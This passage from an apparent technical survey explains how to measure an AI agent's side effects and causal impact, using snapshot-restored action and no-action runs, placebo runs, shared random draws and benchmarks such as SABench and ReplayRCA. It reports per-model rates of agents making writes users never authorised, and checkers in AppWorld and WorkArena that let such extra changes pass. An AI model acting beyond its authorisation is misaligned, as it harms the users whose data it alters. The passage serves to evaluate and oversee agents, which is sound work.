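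The calculation is also infeasible for most software. Krakovna and colleagues computed reachability between every pair of states and said this isn't feasible beyond grid worlds. A shop with 1,000 orders, each with three possible statuses, has 3^1000 states, a number with 478 digits. An agent could easily say that nobody can undo a change, but if it gave a figure such as 0.63, nobody could check it in a shop of that size.

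Such a number can be checked in a very small world with a single goal. *Seen Is Set in Stone* (Zhang, 2026) presents 60 short stories in which an agent may read some records and then travel back in time to change something. Whatever it has read becomes fixed. In one story, the agent has to get a dragon head onto a van, and a photograph taken later may show that the head was left behind. Reading the photograph first reduces the best possible chance of success from 100% to 30%, because if it shows the head left behind, the agent can no longer change that. A program calculates these chances exactly, which amounts to measuring attainable utility for one reward.

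Zhang tested whether models avoid such losses, but did not ask them how large a loss was. In the 30 stories where the optimal policy left a particular record unread, DeepSeek Flash read it in 4% of attempts, Claude Haiku 5.5 in 28%, GPT-6 Luna in 39%, Claude Sonnet 5.5 in 56% and GPT-4o-mini in 72%. A note on every record, warning that reading it could make some changes impossible, cut the rate to 3% for Haiku, 6% for Luna and 1% for Sonnet. The note did not identify the harmful record, so these three models were able to work out which one it was, but often didn't without the reminder. Asking an agent which options it will remove could act as a similar reminder. A correct answer would then be weak evidence that the agent thinks about lost options when nobody asks.

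Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, adapt attainable utility preservation to language-model agents by replacing the Q-values with scores from overseers, which can be smaller models. Their penalty is

Δ(s, a) = Σ |q_i(s, a) − q_i(s, a₀)|,

where q_i is the score from overseer i and a₀ is a cautious baseline action. The system chooses the action with the highest value of U(s, a) − λΔ(s, a), where U is the agent's own rating. After every step it raises λ if the harm exceeded a target rate and lowers λ otherwise.

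Overman and Bayati tested this on MACHIAVELLI, a collection of text adventure games with labelled ethical violations. Claude Sonnet 4.5 played, and five copies of the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 scored its options, each for a different ethical concern. In one game, the violation rate fell from 21.5% without the penalty to 10.9% with a target of 10%, and the average reward fell from 54.0 to 49.0. In a second experiment, the method also kept a coding agent with harmful instructions near the target rates.

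This controls behaviour, but Δ now measures how differently the overseers rate two actions, not lost options. An agent asked to estimate Δ would be predicting those ratings, and running the environment again can't show whether they are correct. The games also had no option to do nothing, so a₀ was the available action with the fewest violations.

### A named outcome

The effect on a named outcome, such as the number of cancelled orders at eight o'clock, is a single number, so it is much easier to state and check. But it covers only the outcomes the tester thought to name.

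Naming an outcome can also reveal the answer. An agent that had never considered linked orders will start looking for them when asked how many the system will cancel. A tester could reduce this problem by doing a few trial runs, using the state differences to find which items tend to change, and asking about some of those along with others that the agent doesn't affect.

Lost options can be named outcomes too. The tester can ask whether staff will still be able to reinstate order 17 in the morning, rather than ask for an average over all states, and can check the answer by trying it in a copy of the resettable shop. For most tests, it is best to ask about a handful of named outcomes and keep the full state difference to catch changes the questions didn't cover.

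### From SafeLife to permission lists

Early tests of side effects were grid games with only one thing the agent could damage, such as a box that it could push permanently into a corner. *SafeLife 1.0* (Wainwright and Eckersley, 2019) introduced a less predictable environment based on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die according to how many living neighbours they have. The agent earns points for creating or removing certain patterns, and may destroy others that earn it nothing. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020) scales attainable utility preservation up to SafeLife, and notes that side effects there unfold over time, whereas those in the older games were immediate.

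SafeLife measures side effects against a run without the agent, not against the starting state. Because some levels involve chance, the software collects 1,000 successive states after the agent's run and 1,000 after the same length of time without it. It averages each set, then computes how many cells of each type would have to move, and how far, to turn one average into the other. A pattern that has shifted slightly therefore counts for less than one that has been destroyed.

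Recent benchmarks for language-model agents have taken another approach and compare the agent's run with a list of permitted changes. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) introduces SABench, which contains 201 office tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. The tasks come from 47 templates and set four kinds of trap: ambiguous requests, look-alike targets, actions that reach further than the user asked, and tempting extra work. SABench defines collateral damage as

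CD = W \ (A_explicit ∪ A_implicit),

which is the set W of writes the agent successfully made, minus those the user authorised and minus a small allowance for bookkeeping. The only bookkeeping it allows is marking an email as read while dealing with it.

The checking program extracts the successful writes from the log of the agent's tool calls. For each write, it records the tool, the action, the target, the altered fields and whether anyone outside the organisation can see the result. It replays the writes in order on the starting state, then checks whether the resulting state meets the goal. It also compares the writes with the permitted ones. These checks do not use a language model. In one task, the user asks for a reply to a client's complaint, and a support ticket about the same problem is also open. Four of the eleven models tested sent the reply and then added a comment to the ticket.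 The replay shows that the goal is met, and the comparison shows that the comment was not permitted.

Each model attempted every task once, giving 2,211 runs, of which 89.2% met the goal. Unauthorised writes occurred in 15.2% of all runs and in 12.8% of the runs that met the goal. Of the 252 runs that met the goal but included an unauthorised write, 192 were on the 45 ambiguous tasks. On these tasks the agent should ask a question first, so any write is a violation, and the goal counts as met whatever the agent does. On the other 156 tasks, 4.1% of the runs that met the goal included an unauthorised write, which is a better estimate of how often an agent does its job but also makes unauthorised writes.

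The models differed much more in their unauthorised writes than in their success at the tasks. GPT-5.4 met the goal in 88.1% of runs and made unauthorised writes in 7.5%, while DeepSeek V3.2 met the goal in 87.6% and made unauthorised writes in 23.9%. Rates of unauthorised writes ranged from 5.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 25.9% for Qwen 3.5 Plus. They were about twice as high when the target had dependent records or the related items were in different tools.

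All these rates depend on which writes the benchmark counts. If only writes visible outside the organisation count, the overall rate falls from 15.2% to 7.6%. Three people independently judged 106 of the writes without seeing the program's verdicts. They reached no clear majority on 28, and their majority verdict matched the program's on 72 of the other 78. Reasonable people can disagree about whether an agent should comment on a related ticket, but a no-action run can show whether the comment exists because of the agent.

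Agent-Diff, which has 224 tasks, applies its permission list to the state difference instead of to the agent's writes. Any change between the starting and final snapshots counts against the agent and fails the task unless it matches an expected change or falls in an ignored field. This rule can catch changes that the system makes in response to the agent, if the replica reproduces them. It also assumes that the agent is the only source of change. Pysklo and colleagues justify this assumption by running each task in its own isolated environment, with no nightly jobs or other users.

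AppWorld, a benchmark of simulated everyday apps, also tests for unexpected changes. In *Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers*, Abrich (2026) took correct runs of 48 AppWorld tasks built from 16 templates and repeated the last write in each. The repeat created an extra change in 5 of the templates, and AppWorld's tests missed it in 2 of those. In one of the two, the agent has to ask coworkers for their share of a dinner bill. The tests check which tables changed and match every new request to a person who owes money, but they don't count the requests, so a run that sends a coworker the same request twice still passes. Adding a test that counts the requests fixed the problem.

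This error occurs in practice. In AppWorld's published results, 29 runs repeated a payment request, and in 6 of them the database held two identical requests. All 29 runs failed their tasks, so none of the repeats led to an undeserved pass. SABench's definition has a similar gap. Because W is a set, it keeps only one copy of identical items, so sending a permitted reply twice would not count as collateral damage.

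Evidence can also disappear before anyone checks it. Abrich examined WorkArena, a benchmark of office tasks in a web browser. A script on the page sets a flag if the agent fills in a field it should have left alone, but submitting the form loads a new page, which usually erases the flag. When the checking program ran once, after submission, it passed all 36 valid runs in which Abrich had filled in an extra field.

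### Permitted, written and caused

Suppose the agent in the shop also cancels order 23 by mistake while cancelling order 17. Order 23 is one of the seven unpaid orders that the nightly job would have cancelled anyway. By morning there are still nine new cancellations, and still seven in the no-action run.

| Cancelled by morning | Permitted by the request | Written by the agent | Caused by the agent |
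|---|---|---|---|
| Order 17 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The linked order | No | No | Yes |
| Order 23 | No | Yes | No |
| Six other unpaid orders | No | No | No |

SABench checks the agent's own writes against the request, which here would find only order 23 and miss the linked order. Agent-Diff's before-and-after rule would find eight forbidden changes, six of them made by the nightly job. The comparison with the no-action run finds changes to order 17 and the linked order. Removing the change to order 17, which was permitted, leaves the change to the linked order as the side effect.

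The no-action comparison has a limitation too, because it doesn't show that the agent cancelled order 23 without permission. That mistake made no difference to the order's status at eight in the morning. It did make a difference at seven the previous evening, and a customer who tried to pay between those times would have noticed. A shopkeeper who wants to know whether the agent follows instructions should look at its writes, but an evaluator scoring the agent's estimate of its impact should use the last column. The evaluator shouldn't mark the agent down for leaving order 23 out of an estimate for eight o'clock.

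In business software, an agent can cause many more changes than it makes directly. According to *Do Enterprise Systems Need Learned World Models?* (2026), one user action can set off changes across several tables and dozens of automatic rules. *World of Workflows* (Gupta, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test environment with more than 4,000 such rules. In one example, an agent assigns two pieces of equipment to an employee. Because the employee now has more than three, one rule lowers their security clearance, and another then takes away any equipment that requires a higher clearance. The agent sees only messages that its assignments succeeded.

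Checking only what the agent wrote can miss other changes that its action triggered. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, an application approves marking an invoice as paid, and the database responds to the update by automatically adding a notification that nobody approved. Checking the invoice confirms the approved change but misses the notification. Their program, EffectMatch, can hold a database update open before it becomes permanent, list everything that changed within it, and undo all of it if the list doesn't match the approval. In tests on 206 business tasks, it let every correct run through and blocked every incorrect update tried. If it can't establish that its list is complete, it classifies the outcome as indeterminate. A tester could sensibly apply the same label to parts of an environment that the snapshots don't cover, instead of assuming that nothing changed there.

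Holding an update open separates the agent's immediate effects from the nightly job's without a no-action run. But it can't capture effects that occur only after the update becomes permanent, such as background rules that run later or a customer's reply. It also can't show what the agent prevented. If the agent wrongly marks an unpaid order as paid, the nightly job won't cancel it. The log will contain the false payment, but the cancellation will appear only in the no-action run.

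## Running both arms from one saved state

Two nights run from the same snapshot can end with different numbers of cancelled orders by chance, so a tester runs each arm several times. The tester also has to check that saving and restoring the shop does not change the outcome.

### One measurement, step by step

For the shop, the procedure has six steps.

1. Write down the question, including the outcome, the no-action baseline and the time at which both arms end. Then save the state.
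2. Start the agent from the snapshot, give it the task and the question, and record its forecast.
3. Restore the snapshot and let the agent do the task. At eight the next morning, count the new cancellations, then ask the agent for its report. Do this several times.
4. Restore the snapshot, let the same night pass without the agent, and count again. Do this several times too.
5. Mix in placebo runs, which are extra nights without the agent that the tester otherwise handles exactly like the agent's nights.
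6. Subtract the mean of the no-action runs from the mean of the action runs to get the average effect.

The tester can ask the agent for its forecast in a separate copy of the shop and then discard that copy. Otherwise the question might remind the agent about linked orders and change how it does the job. However, this makes the test less like ordinary use, where the same agent makes the forecast and then acts on it.

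Every run has to start from the snapshot, not from wherever the previous run stopped. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026) cites a result from ChainSWE, a benchmark in which agents fix a series of bugs. Agents fixed 58.9% of the bugs when they started from a reset copy of the code, but 36.5% when they started from the code as earlier fixes had left it.

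Suppose the tester runs five nights of each kind, and one customer occasionally forgets to pay, which adds a cancellation.

| Runs | New cancellations | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Action arm | 9, 9, 10, 9, 9 | 9.2 |
| No-action arm | 7, 8, 7, 7, 7 | 7.2 |
| Placebo runs | 7, 7, 7, 8, 7 | 7.2 |

The average effect is 9.2 − 7.2 = 2.0 cancellations. Its standard error, the typical size of the error that chance leaves in it, is

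SE = √(s₁²/n₁ + s₀²/n₀),

where s₁ and s₀ are the standard deviations of the outcomes in the two arms and n₁ and n₀ are the numbers of runs. Here the standard error is 0.28. The true average probably lies within about two standard errors of the estimate, so between 1.4 and 2.6. An agent that forecast two cancellations did well, and one that forecast nine did not.

The placebo mean should differ from the no-action mean only by chance. If it were one cancellation higher, something in the test would be adding cancellations, and the tester could not attribute all of the measured difference to the agent. For example, the tester might have run the agent's nights and the placebo nights on a slower machine, where the nightly job started later and caught more unpaid orders.

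Placebo runs start from a restored snapshot, so comparing them with no-action runs doesn't show whether restoring changes the outcome. To find out, the tester also needs some nights that continue from the original state without a restore. *Attributing Agent Failures* separates the two checks. If both arms branch from one restored copy, the comparison between them is valid for that copy, but the tester still has to compare live and restored runs to connect the copy to the original. If the tester restores each arm separately, they also need to check that the two copies are identical, because the copies may differ in hidden ways, such as in their random number streams.

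*Language as Trait, Politeness as Strategy* (2026) uses placebo runs to measure how much replays differ by chance. In its experiments, language models play social-deduction games, in which players try to work out who is secretly working against them. The experimenters saved 30 games at the start of each day of play, then replayed the day with one player's speech rewritten in a different style. The model behind the players can answer the same prompt differently even at temperature 0, the setting meant to make it most predictable. For each player and day, the experimenters therefore compared the rewritten replays with two placebo replays, in which no speech was rewritten. To reduce chance differences, all the replays reused the model's stored answers up to the first rewritten speech.

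### How many runs it takes

Many outcomes have only two values, such as whether a particular customer still has an open order in the morning. If the probability of "yes" is p₁ with the agent and p₀ without it, and each arm has n runs, the standard error is

SE = √((p₁(1 − p₁) + p₀(1 − p₀))/n).

This is largest when both probabilities are 50%, where it becomes √(0.5/n).

| Runs per arm | Standard error |
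|---|---|
| 5 | 0.32 |
| 20 | 0.16 |
| 50 | 0.10 |
| 200 | 0.05 |
| 5,000 | 0.01 |

With only five runs per arm, an agent's action that raises the probability of an outcome from 40% to 60% will appear to lower it about one time in six. Halving the standard error takes four times as many runs, so a tester who wants a standard error of 0.05 needs about 400 runs in total to check one forecast about one outcome from one starting state. The same runs can check forecasts about other outcomes, so it makes sense to ask the agent about several at once.

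Less variable outcomes need far fewer runs. If both probabilities are near 5%, 38 runs per arm give a standard error of 0.05. If the night without the agent always ends the same way, one no-action run is enough. In that case, 100 action runs give the same standard error even if the agent has a 50% chance of success.

Scoring a report requires a different comparison because the report concerns the one run the agent just completed. The tester can subtract the no-action average from that run's outcome, but the result can be wrong if chance affected the run. In the third action run above, the customer forgot to pay and ten orders were cancelled. The subtraction gives 10 − 7.2 = 2.8, although the agent caused only two cancellations. To avoid this error, the tester needs a no-action run in which the same customer also forgets to pay.

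### Measured outcomes, then hidden

Researchers used restorable computer systems to check causal estimates well before anyone tested language-model agents this way. In *Evaluating Causal Models by Comparing Interventional Distributions*, Garant and Jensen (2016) wanted to test methods that estimate effects from observational data, where nobody assigned the treatments at random. For example, a database administrator may give extra memory to the most demanding queries. If those queries are still the slowest, extra memory will appear to slow queries down in a naive comparison. Some methods try to correct for this, but their estimates are hard to check because each query ran with only one setting.

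Garant and Jensen chose software partly because an experimenter can recover its earlier state and run the same job under every combination of settings. They used three systems:

- In Postgres, a database program, they ran each query with different settings for indexing, memory and the estimated cost of reading from disk.
- With the Java Development Kit, they compiled and tested each program under different settings, such as with and without compiler optimisation.
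- On the web, they requested each page with and without compression, through a proxy server or directly, and as a desktop or mobile browser.

They then hid all but one result for each query, program or page. Which result they kept depended on a characteristic of the item, such as the number of rows a query returned, so that the remaining data had the same kind of bias as the administrator's records. The methods estimated the effects of the settings from this reduced data, and Garant and Jensen compared those estimates with the effects they had measured.

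They measured error with the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the estimated and measured probabilities of each outcome. If a method estimates that a setting makes 70% of queries fast and 30% slow, and the true split is even, the distance is 0.2. Older measures counted how many arrows were wrong in a diagram of what causes what. In one of their examples, two diagrams get the same score because each lacks one arrow, but the resulting estimates are off by 0.68 and 0.08. Similarly, an agent can know that cancelling an order affects other orders but be badly wrong about how many.

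In *The Case for Evaluating Causal Models Using Interventional Measures and Empirical Data*, Gentzel, Garant and Jensen (2019) measured 11,252 database queries under 8 combinations of settings, 473 Java programs under 16, and 4,350 websites under 8. The Java measurements alone took 35 days of processor time. The experimenters deleted compiled files between runs instead of restoring full snapshots, and they kept the database's shared cache very small so that one query wouldn't speed up the next. They could not restore the live websites, so those comparisons assume that a site did not change between requests.

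Gentzel and colleagues also surveyed 111 computer science papers on causal modelling, published from 2014 to 2018. Of the 91 that included an evaluation, only 6 (7%) used real data and compared estimates with effects measured by intervening. Most used synthetic data, where the researcher writes the program that generates the outcomes and so knows the right answer. Of the 61 that used real data, 16 only inspected the results by eye.

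Synthetic data can lead to different conclusions than real systems do. In the 2016 experiments, the methods made larger errors on the real systems in eight of nine comparisons with synthetic data of matching size. The best method on Postgres did worse than the worst method on any of the synthetic sets. Gentzel and colleagues then generated synthetic data from models fitted to the real data, which should have made the two more alike. The ranking of three methods stayed the same for the web requests but changed for Postgres. This is a good reason to test agents' estimates in working software instead of invented stories with a known answer.

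Like these methods, an agent reporting its impact has one outcome and must work out the other. But the methods learned from hundreds or thousands of items, while the agent has one night and what it knows about the shop. The agent's tester also needs a much more thorough reset, because an agent changes the shop, whereas a compiler setting leaves the Java program's source code unchanged.

Gentzel, Pruthi and Jensen (2021), in *How and Why to Use Experimental Data to Evaluate Methods*, extend the approach to randomised trials, in which each person gets only one treatment. For each person, a program picks a treatment with a probability that depends on a characteristic such as age, and keeps the person's record only if they actually received that treatment. With two equally common treatments, this keeps about half the records on average, however strongly the characteristic affects the choice.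 The experimenters then compare a method's estimate from this biased sample with the average effect in the full trial. Others had done this occasionally since at least 2011, but Gentzel and colleagues formalised it and tested seven methods on 37 data sets from trials, software, simulators and records with synthetic outcomes. The methods performed similarly on the first three kinds of data and differed more on the synthetic outcomes.

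Trials greatly increase the supply of test data, but they reveal only average effects, not the effect on any one person. Cheng, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation Methods and Measures for Causal Learning Algorithms*, define an error measure for individual effects that requires both outcomes for every unit:

PEHE = (1/n) · Σ (Y1 − Y0 − estimate)², summed over the n units.

Suppose an agent adds two cancellations in one shop and prevents two in another, and forecasts zero for both. Its error in the average effect is zero, but its PEHE is 4. A tester with a resettable environment can catch such errors by running both arms for each shop.

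### Why a second try needs a placebo

*ReplayRCA* applies the procedure to failed agent runs in a simulated online retailer, where the agent issues refunds, cancels orders, sends emails and adjusts stock. Another model, the diagnoser, reads the record of a failed run and proposes one replacement action at one step. The software restores the state before that step, carries out the replacement and lets the original agent continue on its own. It does this five times, then runs five placebo runs that repeat the agent's original action instead. The score, which *ReplayRCA* calls causal repair, is the success rate with the replacement minus the placebo success rate.

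Without the placebo, the diagnoser would get credit for the agent's luck. Agents make random choices, so an agent that failed once may succeed on a second try. To measure this, the experimenters picked a random step in each failed run, repeated the agent's own action there and let the agent continue. The agent succeeded 27.7% of the time, although nobody had corrected anything. After they subtracted the placebo, the score was −0.6 points, about zero, as it should be.

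One failed run shows the difference a placebo can make. The agent had to compensate a customer for late deliveries, and its confirmation email was missing or incomplete. Most diagnosers replaced the email at step 43. Seven of them each got five successes out of five, against one out of five in the placebo runs, for a score of +80 points. Gemini 3.8 Flash instead changed the amount of a refund at step 42 and got no successes. In the placebo runs for that step, the agent repeated its original refund and succeeded three times out of five, presumably because it then wrote the email afresh, so the changed refund scored −60 points. Without the placebo, the change would have looked like a harmless failure to help. With so few runs, even this difference could be luck. If the change had no effect, all three successes would fall in the placebo group one time in twelve.

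The experimenters kept only cases with stable outcomes. For a failure to qualify, the agent had to fail at least two of three fresh attempts at the task. The experimenters then replayed its original action five times from just before its first irreversible step, and kept the failure only if at most one of the five continuations succeeded. They kept some successful runs, by the opposite rule, for another experiment. Of 143 candidates, 103 passed, including 62 failures that succeeded on average in 3.5% of replays. The screening covered only one step in each run, so an agent could still often recover from other steps, as it did at step 42.

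This screening suits a study of repairs, since a run that often recovers without intervention provides little evidence about the diagnoser. But it would distort a test of impact estimates by removing the unstable cases, where the outcome depends heavily on chance and an agent's impact is hardest to estimate.

Across the 62 failures, the scores ranged from +32.3 points for Claude Haiku 5.5 to +51.3 for Grok 4.7. None of the 78 pairwise differences between models was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Subtracting the placebo changed the models' ranking. Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro had almost the same raw success rate (53.5% and 53.2%) but scored +48.4 and +42.3, mostly because DeepSeek V4 Pro chose steps from which the agent more often recovered unaided.

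Ranking the diagnosers by how often they agreed with one another would also have changed the order. GPT-6 Astra chose the most popular step in 87% of cases, more often than any other model, but came eighth on causal repair. Agreement about where a run went wrong is therefore a poor substitute for measuring what a correction does. But the diagnosers did not estimate how much their corrections would help, so these scores measure the effects of the corrections, not the accuracy of any estimate.

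Using one continuation per arm instead of five would have changed a model's overall score by only 3.2 points on average, because errors on separate cases partly cancel. The number of cases limited precision more. Reliably detecting a 10-point difference between two models would take about 84 cases, and a 5-point difference about 337. A tester comparing agents should therefore use many starting states with a few runs each, but checking whether one particular forecast was right requires many runs from the state where it was made.

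A model's answers also vary between runs. When GPT-6 Luna diagnosed the same 62 failures a second time, its overall score fell only from +37.1 to +33.5, but its score on a single case changed by 21 points on average. Anyone judging a single forecast should therefore ask for it more than once.

### The same contrast as a training signal

*Counterfactual Rollout Replay* uses the difference between two branches to train a programming agent. The agent tries to fix a reported problem in a software project, and hidden tests pass or fail the result. The standard method, GRPO, gives every action in a run the same credit, based on how the run's result compares with the average of several attempts at the task. A useful early decision in a failed run therefore gets the same blame as the edit that broke the program.

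The replay method picks up to four steps at which the agent was uncertain, giving preference to actions that change something. At each one, it restores the earlier state, has the agent take a different action and continue, and runs the tests on the result. The credit for the original action is

R(original run) − R(alternative run),

where R is 1 if the tests pass and 0 if they fail. In one example, the agent read a test file, found the number it needed to change and succeeded. In the alternative run it read the documentation instead and failed, so reading the test file got a credit of 1.

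One pair of runs is weak evidence about one action, since the second attempt might have failed anyway. But training uses tens of thousands of pairs, which only need to be informative on average. After training for the same time on the same computers, the agent trained with replay solved 41.7% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real programming problems, while the agent trained with GRPO solved 36.7%. This comparison includes the time replay spent on the extra branches, which GRPO used to collect over 50% more runs.

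The experimenters also tested whether the extra branches helped only by supplying better runs to learn from. In a smaller experiment with equal computing time, GRPO gave 33.3%, training on the better of the two branches gave 34.4%, and using the difference between them as credit gave 36.2%. This suggests that the measured difference is itself useful, although it doesn't show how accurate any single difference is.

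The method's advantage over GRPO depends on resets using little compute. The full training run used 321 hours of processor time on H100s, a type of AI chip, including 133 for the extra branches. When the experimenters counted saving, restoring and replaying as using four times as much compute as they actually did, the method did no better than GRPO.

Unstable tasks would add false differences, so the experimenters ran each task's known correct solution three times in separate sandboxes, varying the random seed and test order. They kept a task only if every test gave the same result each time. This removed 6.8% of the tasks from one source and 9.4% from the other, leaving 3,472. They also supplied software packages from a frozen copy and replayed recorded responses to web requests.

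Three runs catch only the most unstable tasks. If a test fails at random one time in ten, three runs will agree 73% of the time and the task will stay in. The filter also checks only the correct solution, so it can miss instability that appears when an agent does something else. *Counterfactual Rollout Replay* points out that averaging over more runs reduces random noise but does not correct a replay that is wrong in the same way every time.

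### Another action or none

*ReplayRCA* and *Counterfactual Rollout Replay* both compare one action with another, so neither measures the difference between an agent acting and no agent acting.

Comparing an action with doing nothing can give a different number from comparing it with another action. In the shop, cancelling order 17 directly causes two cancellations, while separating it from the linked order before cancelling it causes one. The difference between the two actions is one, so an agent that correctly forecast two cancellations would appear to be wrong if scored against that difference. A tester who has compared each action with doing nothing can subtract the results to compare the actions, but cannot recover either action's impact from the difference alone.

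*Bridge Evidence* (2026) comes closer to a comparison with nothing. It studies agents that search for documents over several steps. The experimenters delete one of the ten documents a search returned, keep everything before that point the same, and let the agent continue. They attribute any later difference in the agent's behavior to the missing document alone. This is justified only if the agent would otherwise have repeated itself exactly, which a placebo run with all ten documents would test. Even then, the experiment removes something the agent might have read, and the agent keeps working in both branches.

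Using no agent as the comparison changes the measurement in three ways. Side effects of the agent's presence, such as locking a record by opening it, count towards its impact, whereas they cancel out if the agent works in both arms. The arms also need a fixed end time, because a run in *ReplayRCA* normally ends when the agent declares the task complete, which can't happen in an arm without an agent. Finally, the placebo has to be a separate set of runs, whereas in *ReplayRCA* it serves as the comparison arm.

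The no-action arm can be simple when nothing changes unless the agent acts, as in the simulated retailer of *ReplayRCA*. The experimenters confirmed that an agent that does nothing fails all 720 task instances they checked. An agent's average effect on completion of these tasks is therefore its success rate. For example, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash completed 60% of 30 late-delivery tasks at the second-highest level of difficulty, so its average effect on completion was 0.60.

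In a shop with a nightly job and forgetful customers, results vary in the no-action arm, so it has to be run repeatedly. These runs are cheap because they use no language model. If the two arms vary equally and an action run costs 100 times as much as a no-action run, the most efficient plan is ten no-action runs for every action run. Compared with one no-action run for every action run, this adds about 9% to the cost and reduces the standard error by about a quarter.

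## When two runs are a fair comparison

The third premise is that the two runs differ only in whether the agent acted. Chance, sensitivity to tiny disturbances and gaps in the snapshot can all violate this premise. Averaging over many runs can remove much of the effect of chance, but an agent's report usually concerns a single night, where one unintended difference can invalidate the comparison.

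### What two percentages leave open

Suppose the shop's agent emails a customer, and the tester wants to know whether the customer places another order by morning. Over many runs, the customer does so on 60% of nights with the agent and 50% of nights without it. The average effect is 10 percentage points, but the share of nights on which the agent changed the outcome could be anywhere from 10% to 90%.

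Let c be the probability that the customer would order only if the agent stayed away. Without the agent, the customer orders with probability 0.5, so the probability of an order either way is 0.5 − c. With the agent, the customer orders with probability 0.6, so the probability of an order only if the agent acts is 0.6 − (0.5 − c), or 0.1 + c. That leaves a probability of 0.4 − c for no order either way. No probability can be negative, so c is between 0 and 0.4. The agent changes the outcome with probability c + (0.1 + c) = 0.1 + 2c, which is between 0.1 and 0.9.

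| | c = 0 | c = 0.2 (the two outcomes are unrelated) | c = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orders either way | 50% | 30% | 10% |
| Orders only if the agent acts | 10% | 30% | 50% |
| Orders only if the agent stays away | 0% | 20% | 40% |
| Orders in neither case | 40% | 20% | 0% |
| Agent changes the outcome | 10% | 50% | 90% |

In the first column, the email never loses the shop an order. In the last, it wins an order on 50% of nights and loses one on 40%. More runs would give more precise estimates of the 60% and the 50%, but no information about c. *Quantifying Individual Risk for Binary Outcomes* (2024) gives the same limits for the share of people whom a treatment harms, and notes that randomising the treatment cannot narrow them. The extremes arise only in unusual circumstances, but the two percentages don't rule them out. The same problem arises when outcomes aren't yes-or-no. According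 to *Partial Identification of Distributional Treatment Effects in Panel Data* (2024), the mean effect can be calculated from the separate distributions of the two outcomes, but the spread of effects depends on their joint distribution.

If an outcome has probability p₁ with the agent and p₀ without it, the share of outcomes the agent changes lies between |p₁ − p₀| and the smaller of p₁ + p₀ and 2 − p₁ − p₀. If the customer never orders without the agent, both limits equal p₁, so the share is exactly p₁. An evaluator who wants to know how often the agent makes a difference should therefore look for outcomes that almost always or almost never happen without it. Otherwise, the evaluator has to decide how to pair nights with the agent and nights without it.

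### Sharing the random draws

Common random numbers pair the two runs by giving both arms the same random draws. Suppose the shop's simulator draws a number U between 0 and 1 for the customer, who orders if U is below 0.6 with the email or below 0.5 without it. If both arms use the same U, they differ only when it falls between 0.5 and 0.6, which happens on one night in ten, and the tester can identify those nights.

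Sharing draws can save runs as well. With M pairs of runs, the variance of the estimated average effect is

(Var(Y1) + Var(Y0) − 2·Cov(Y1, Y0)) / M,

so the estimate becomes more precise when the two outcomes tend to rise and fall together. In this example, a standard error of 0.05 takes 196 pairs with independent draws and 36 with shared ones.

Starting both arms from the same random seed is the usual way to share draws, but it often fails because the two programs may use the same sequence of numbers for different things. *Realizing Common Random Numbers* (Buffalo, Pearson and Klein, 2026) shows this with a simulated epidemic. The first number determines whether person 1 catches the disease. If they do, the second sets their incubation time and the third determines whether person 2 catches it. If person 1 is vaccinated and the vaccine works, the program doesn't draw an incubation time, so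 the second number determines whether person 2 is infected. Person 2 may therefore fall ill or stay well because of a vaccination that has no bearing on their risk. In the shop, sending one email with a randomly generated message number could similarly change the random draws for every later customer.

One way to keep two runs aligned is to compute each random number from the seed and a label for the event, such as "customer 12, Tuesday, forgets to pay", so that extra events in one arm don't change the numbers drawn for other events. *Noise-free comparison of stochastic agent-based simulations using common random numbers* (Klein, Abeysuriya and colleagues, 2024) uses a related method in disease models that simulate each person separately. Every kind of decision has its own random stream, and every person has a fixed place in it. In some applications this cut the number of simulations needed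 for a given precision more than tenfold. A tester can look for misaligned draws by adding an event that uses up a random number and does nothing else, such as a vaccine with no efficacy. If the results change, the draws are misaligned, but unchanged results don't prove that they are aligned.

### Who decides what counts as the same luck

An evaluator who labels events must decide which events in the two arms are the same. In an example from Buffalo and colleagues, a patient has an appointment with one health worker in the first scenario and with a different, equally infectious worker in the second. If the random number is tied to the appointment, the patient gets the same draw with either worker, and the comparison shows what else changed. If it is tied to the pair of people, a new worker means a new draw, and the patient's two outcomes can't be compared individually. Both choices give valid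 averages. Buffalo and colleagues regard the decision as a modelling assumption that no software can make automatically.

The rule that turns a draw into an outcome also matters. Suppose that without the email the customer orders when U is at least 0.5, rather than below 0.5. The probability is still 50%, but the outcomes in the two arms now match only when U is between 0.5 and 0.6, so the agent changes the outcome on 90% of nights. A standard error of 0.05 would take 356 pairs, more than if the arms didn't share draws. We couldn't distinguish the two simulators with any number of separate runs, because both give a 60% chance of an order with the email and 50% without it.

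In a simulator, the share of nights on which the agent matters depends partly on how someone wrote the program. The share is still meaningful, because if the program makes a particular customer forgetful on Tuesday whether or not the agent is there, an agent can know this and use it. But an evaluator who scores such an estimate should explain in the question how runs with and without the agent are paired, because an agent that assumed a different pairing could understand the shop equally well and give a different answer.

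An agent reporting its own impact has seen only one of the two runs being compared. It must infer what luck produced that run and what the same luck would have produced without the agent. *Look Back* (Kim, Abbasov et al., 2026) builds this inference into the training of agents. In its simplest test, an agent sees a target number and picks a number, the environment adds random noise to the pick, and the reward falls with the squared distance between the result and the target. If the target is 3, the agent picks 1 and the result is 4, then the noise must have been 3. With the same noise, picking 0 would have hit the target exactly, and picking 3 would have given 6. Picking 3 is still best on average because the noise averages zero, and only somebody who had seen the result could know that 0 was better for this draw.

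An observation usually reveals only part of the noise, so the method predicts the alternative outcome under each version of the noise that could have produced that observation. Kim and colleagues also tried this on a browser game in which a dinosaur jumps over obstacles. They trained some agents by comparing each action with alternatives that faced the same obstacles, and others by comparing it with alternatives that faced newly drawn ones. The first group hit 3.3% of obstacles and the second hit 7.3%, though the second group's results varied widely between training runs. When learned models supplied the alternatives, the figures were 3.8% and 7.9%.

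Different causal models can fit the same environment but give different results for what would have happened in a particular case, as the two rules for U do. Kim and colleagues prove that this doesn't harm their training method, which only needs updates to be right on average. Any model that matches the environment's probabilities meets that requirement, and the choice of model affects only how much the updates vary. But a shopkeeper who asks what difference the agent made last night can get different answers from two models that agree on every average.

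In the earlier run with ten cancellations, an agent that spots the forgetful customer can reason that the customer would have forgotten anyway and correctly report an impact of two.

### When a trivial act changes everything

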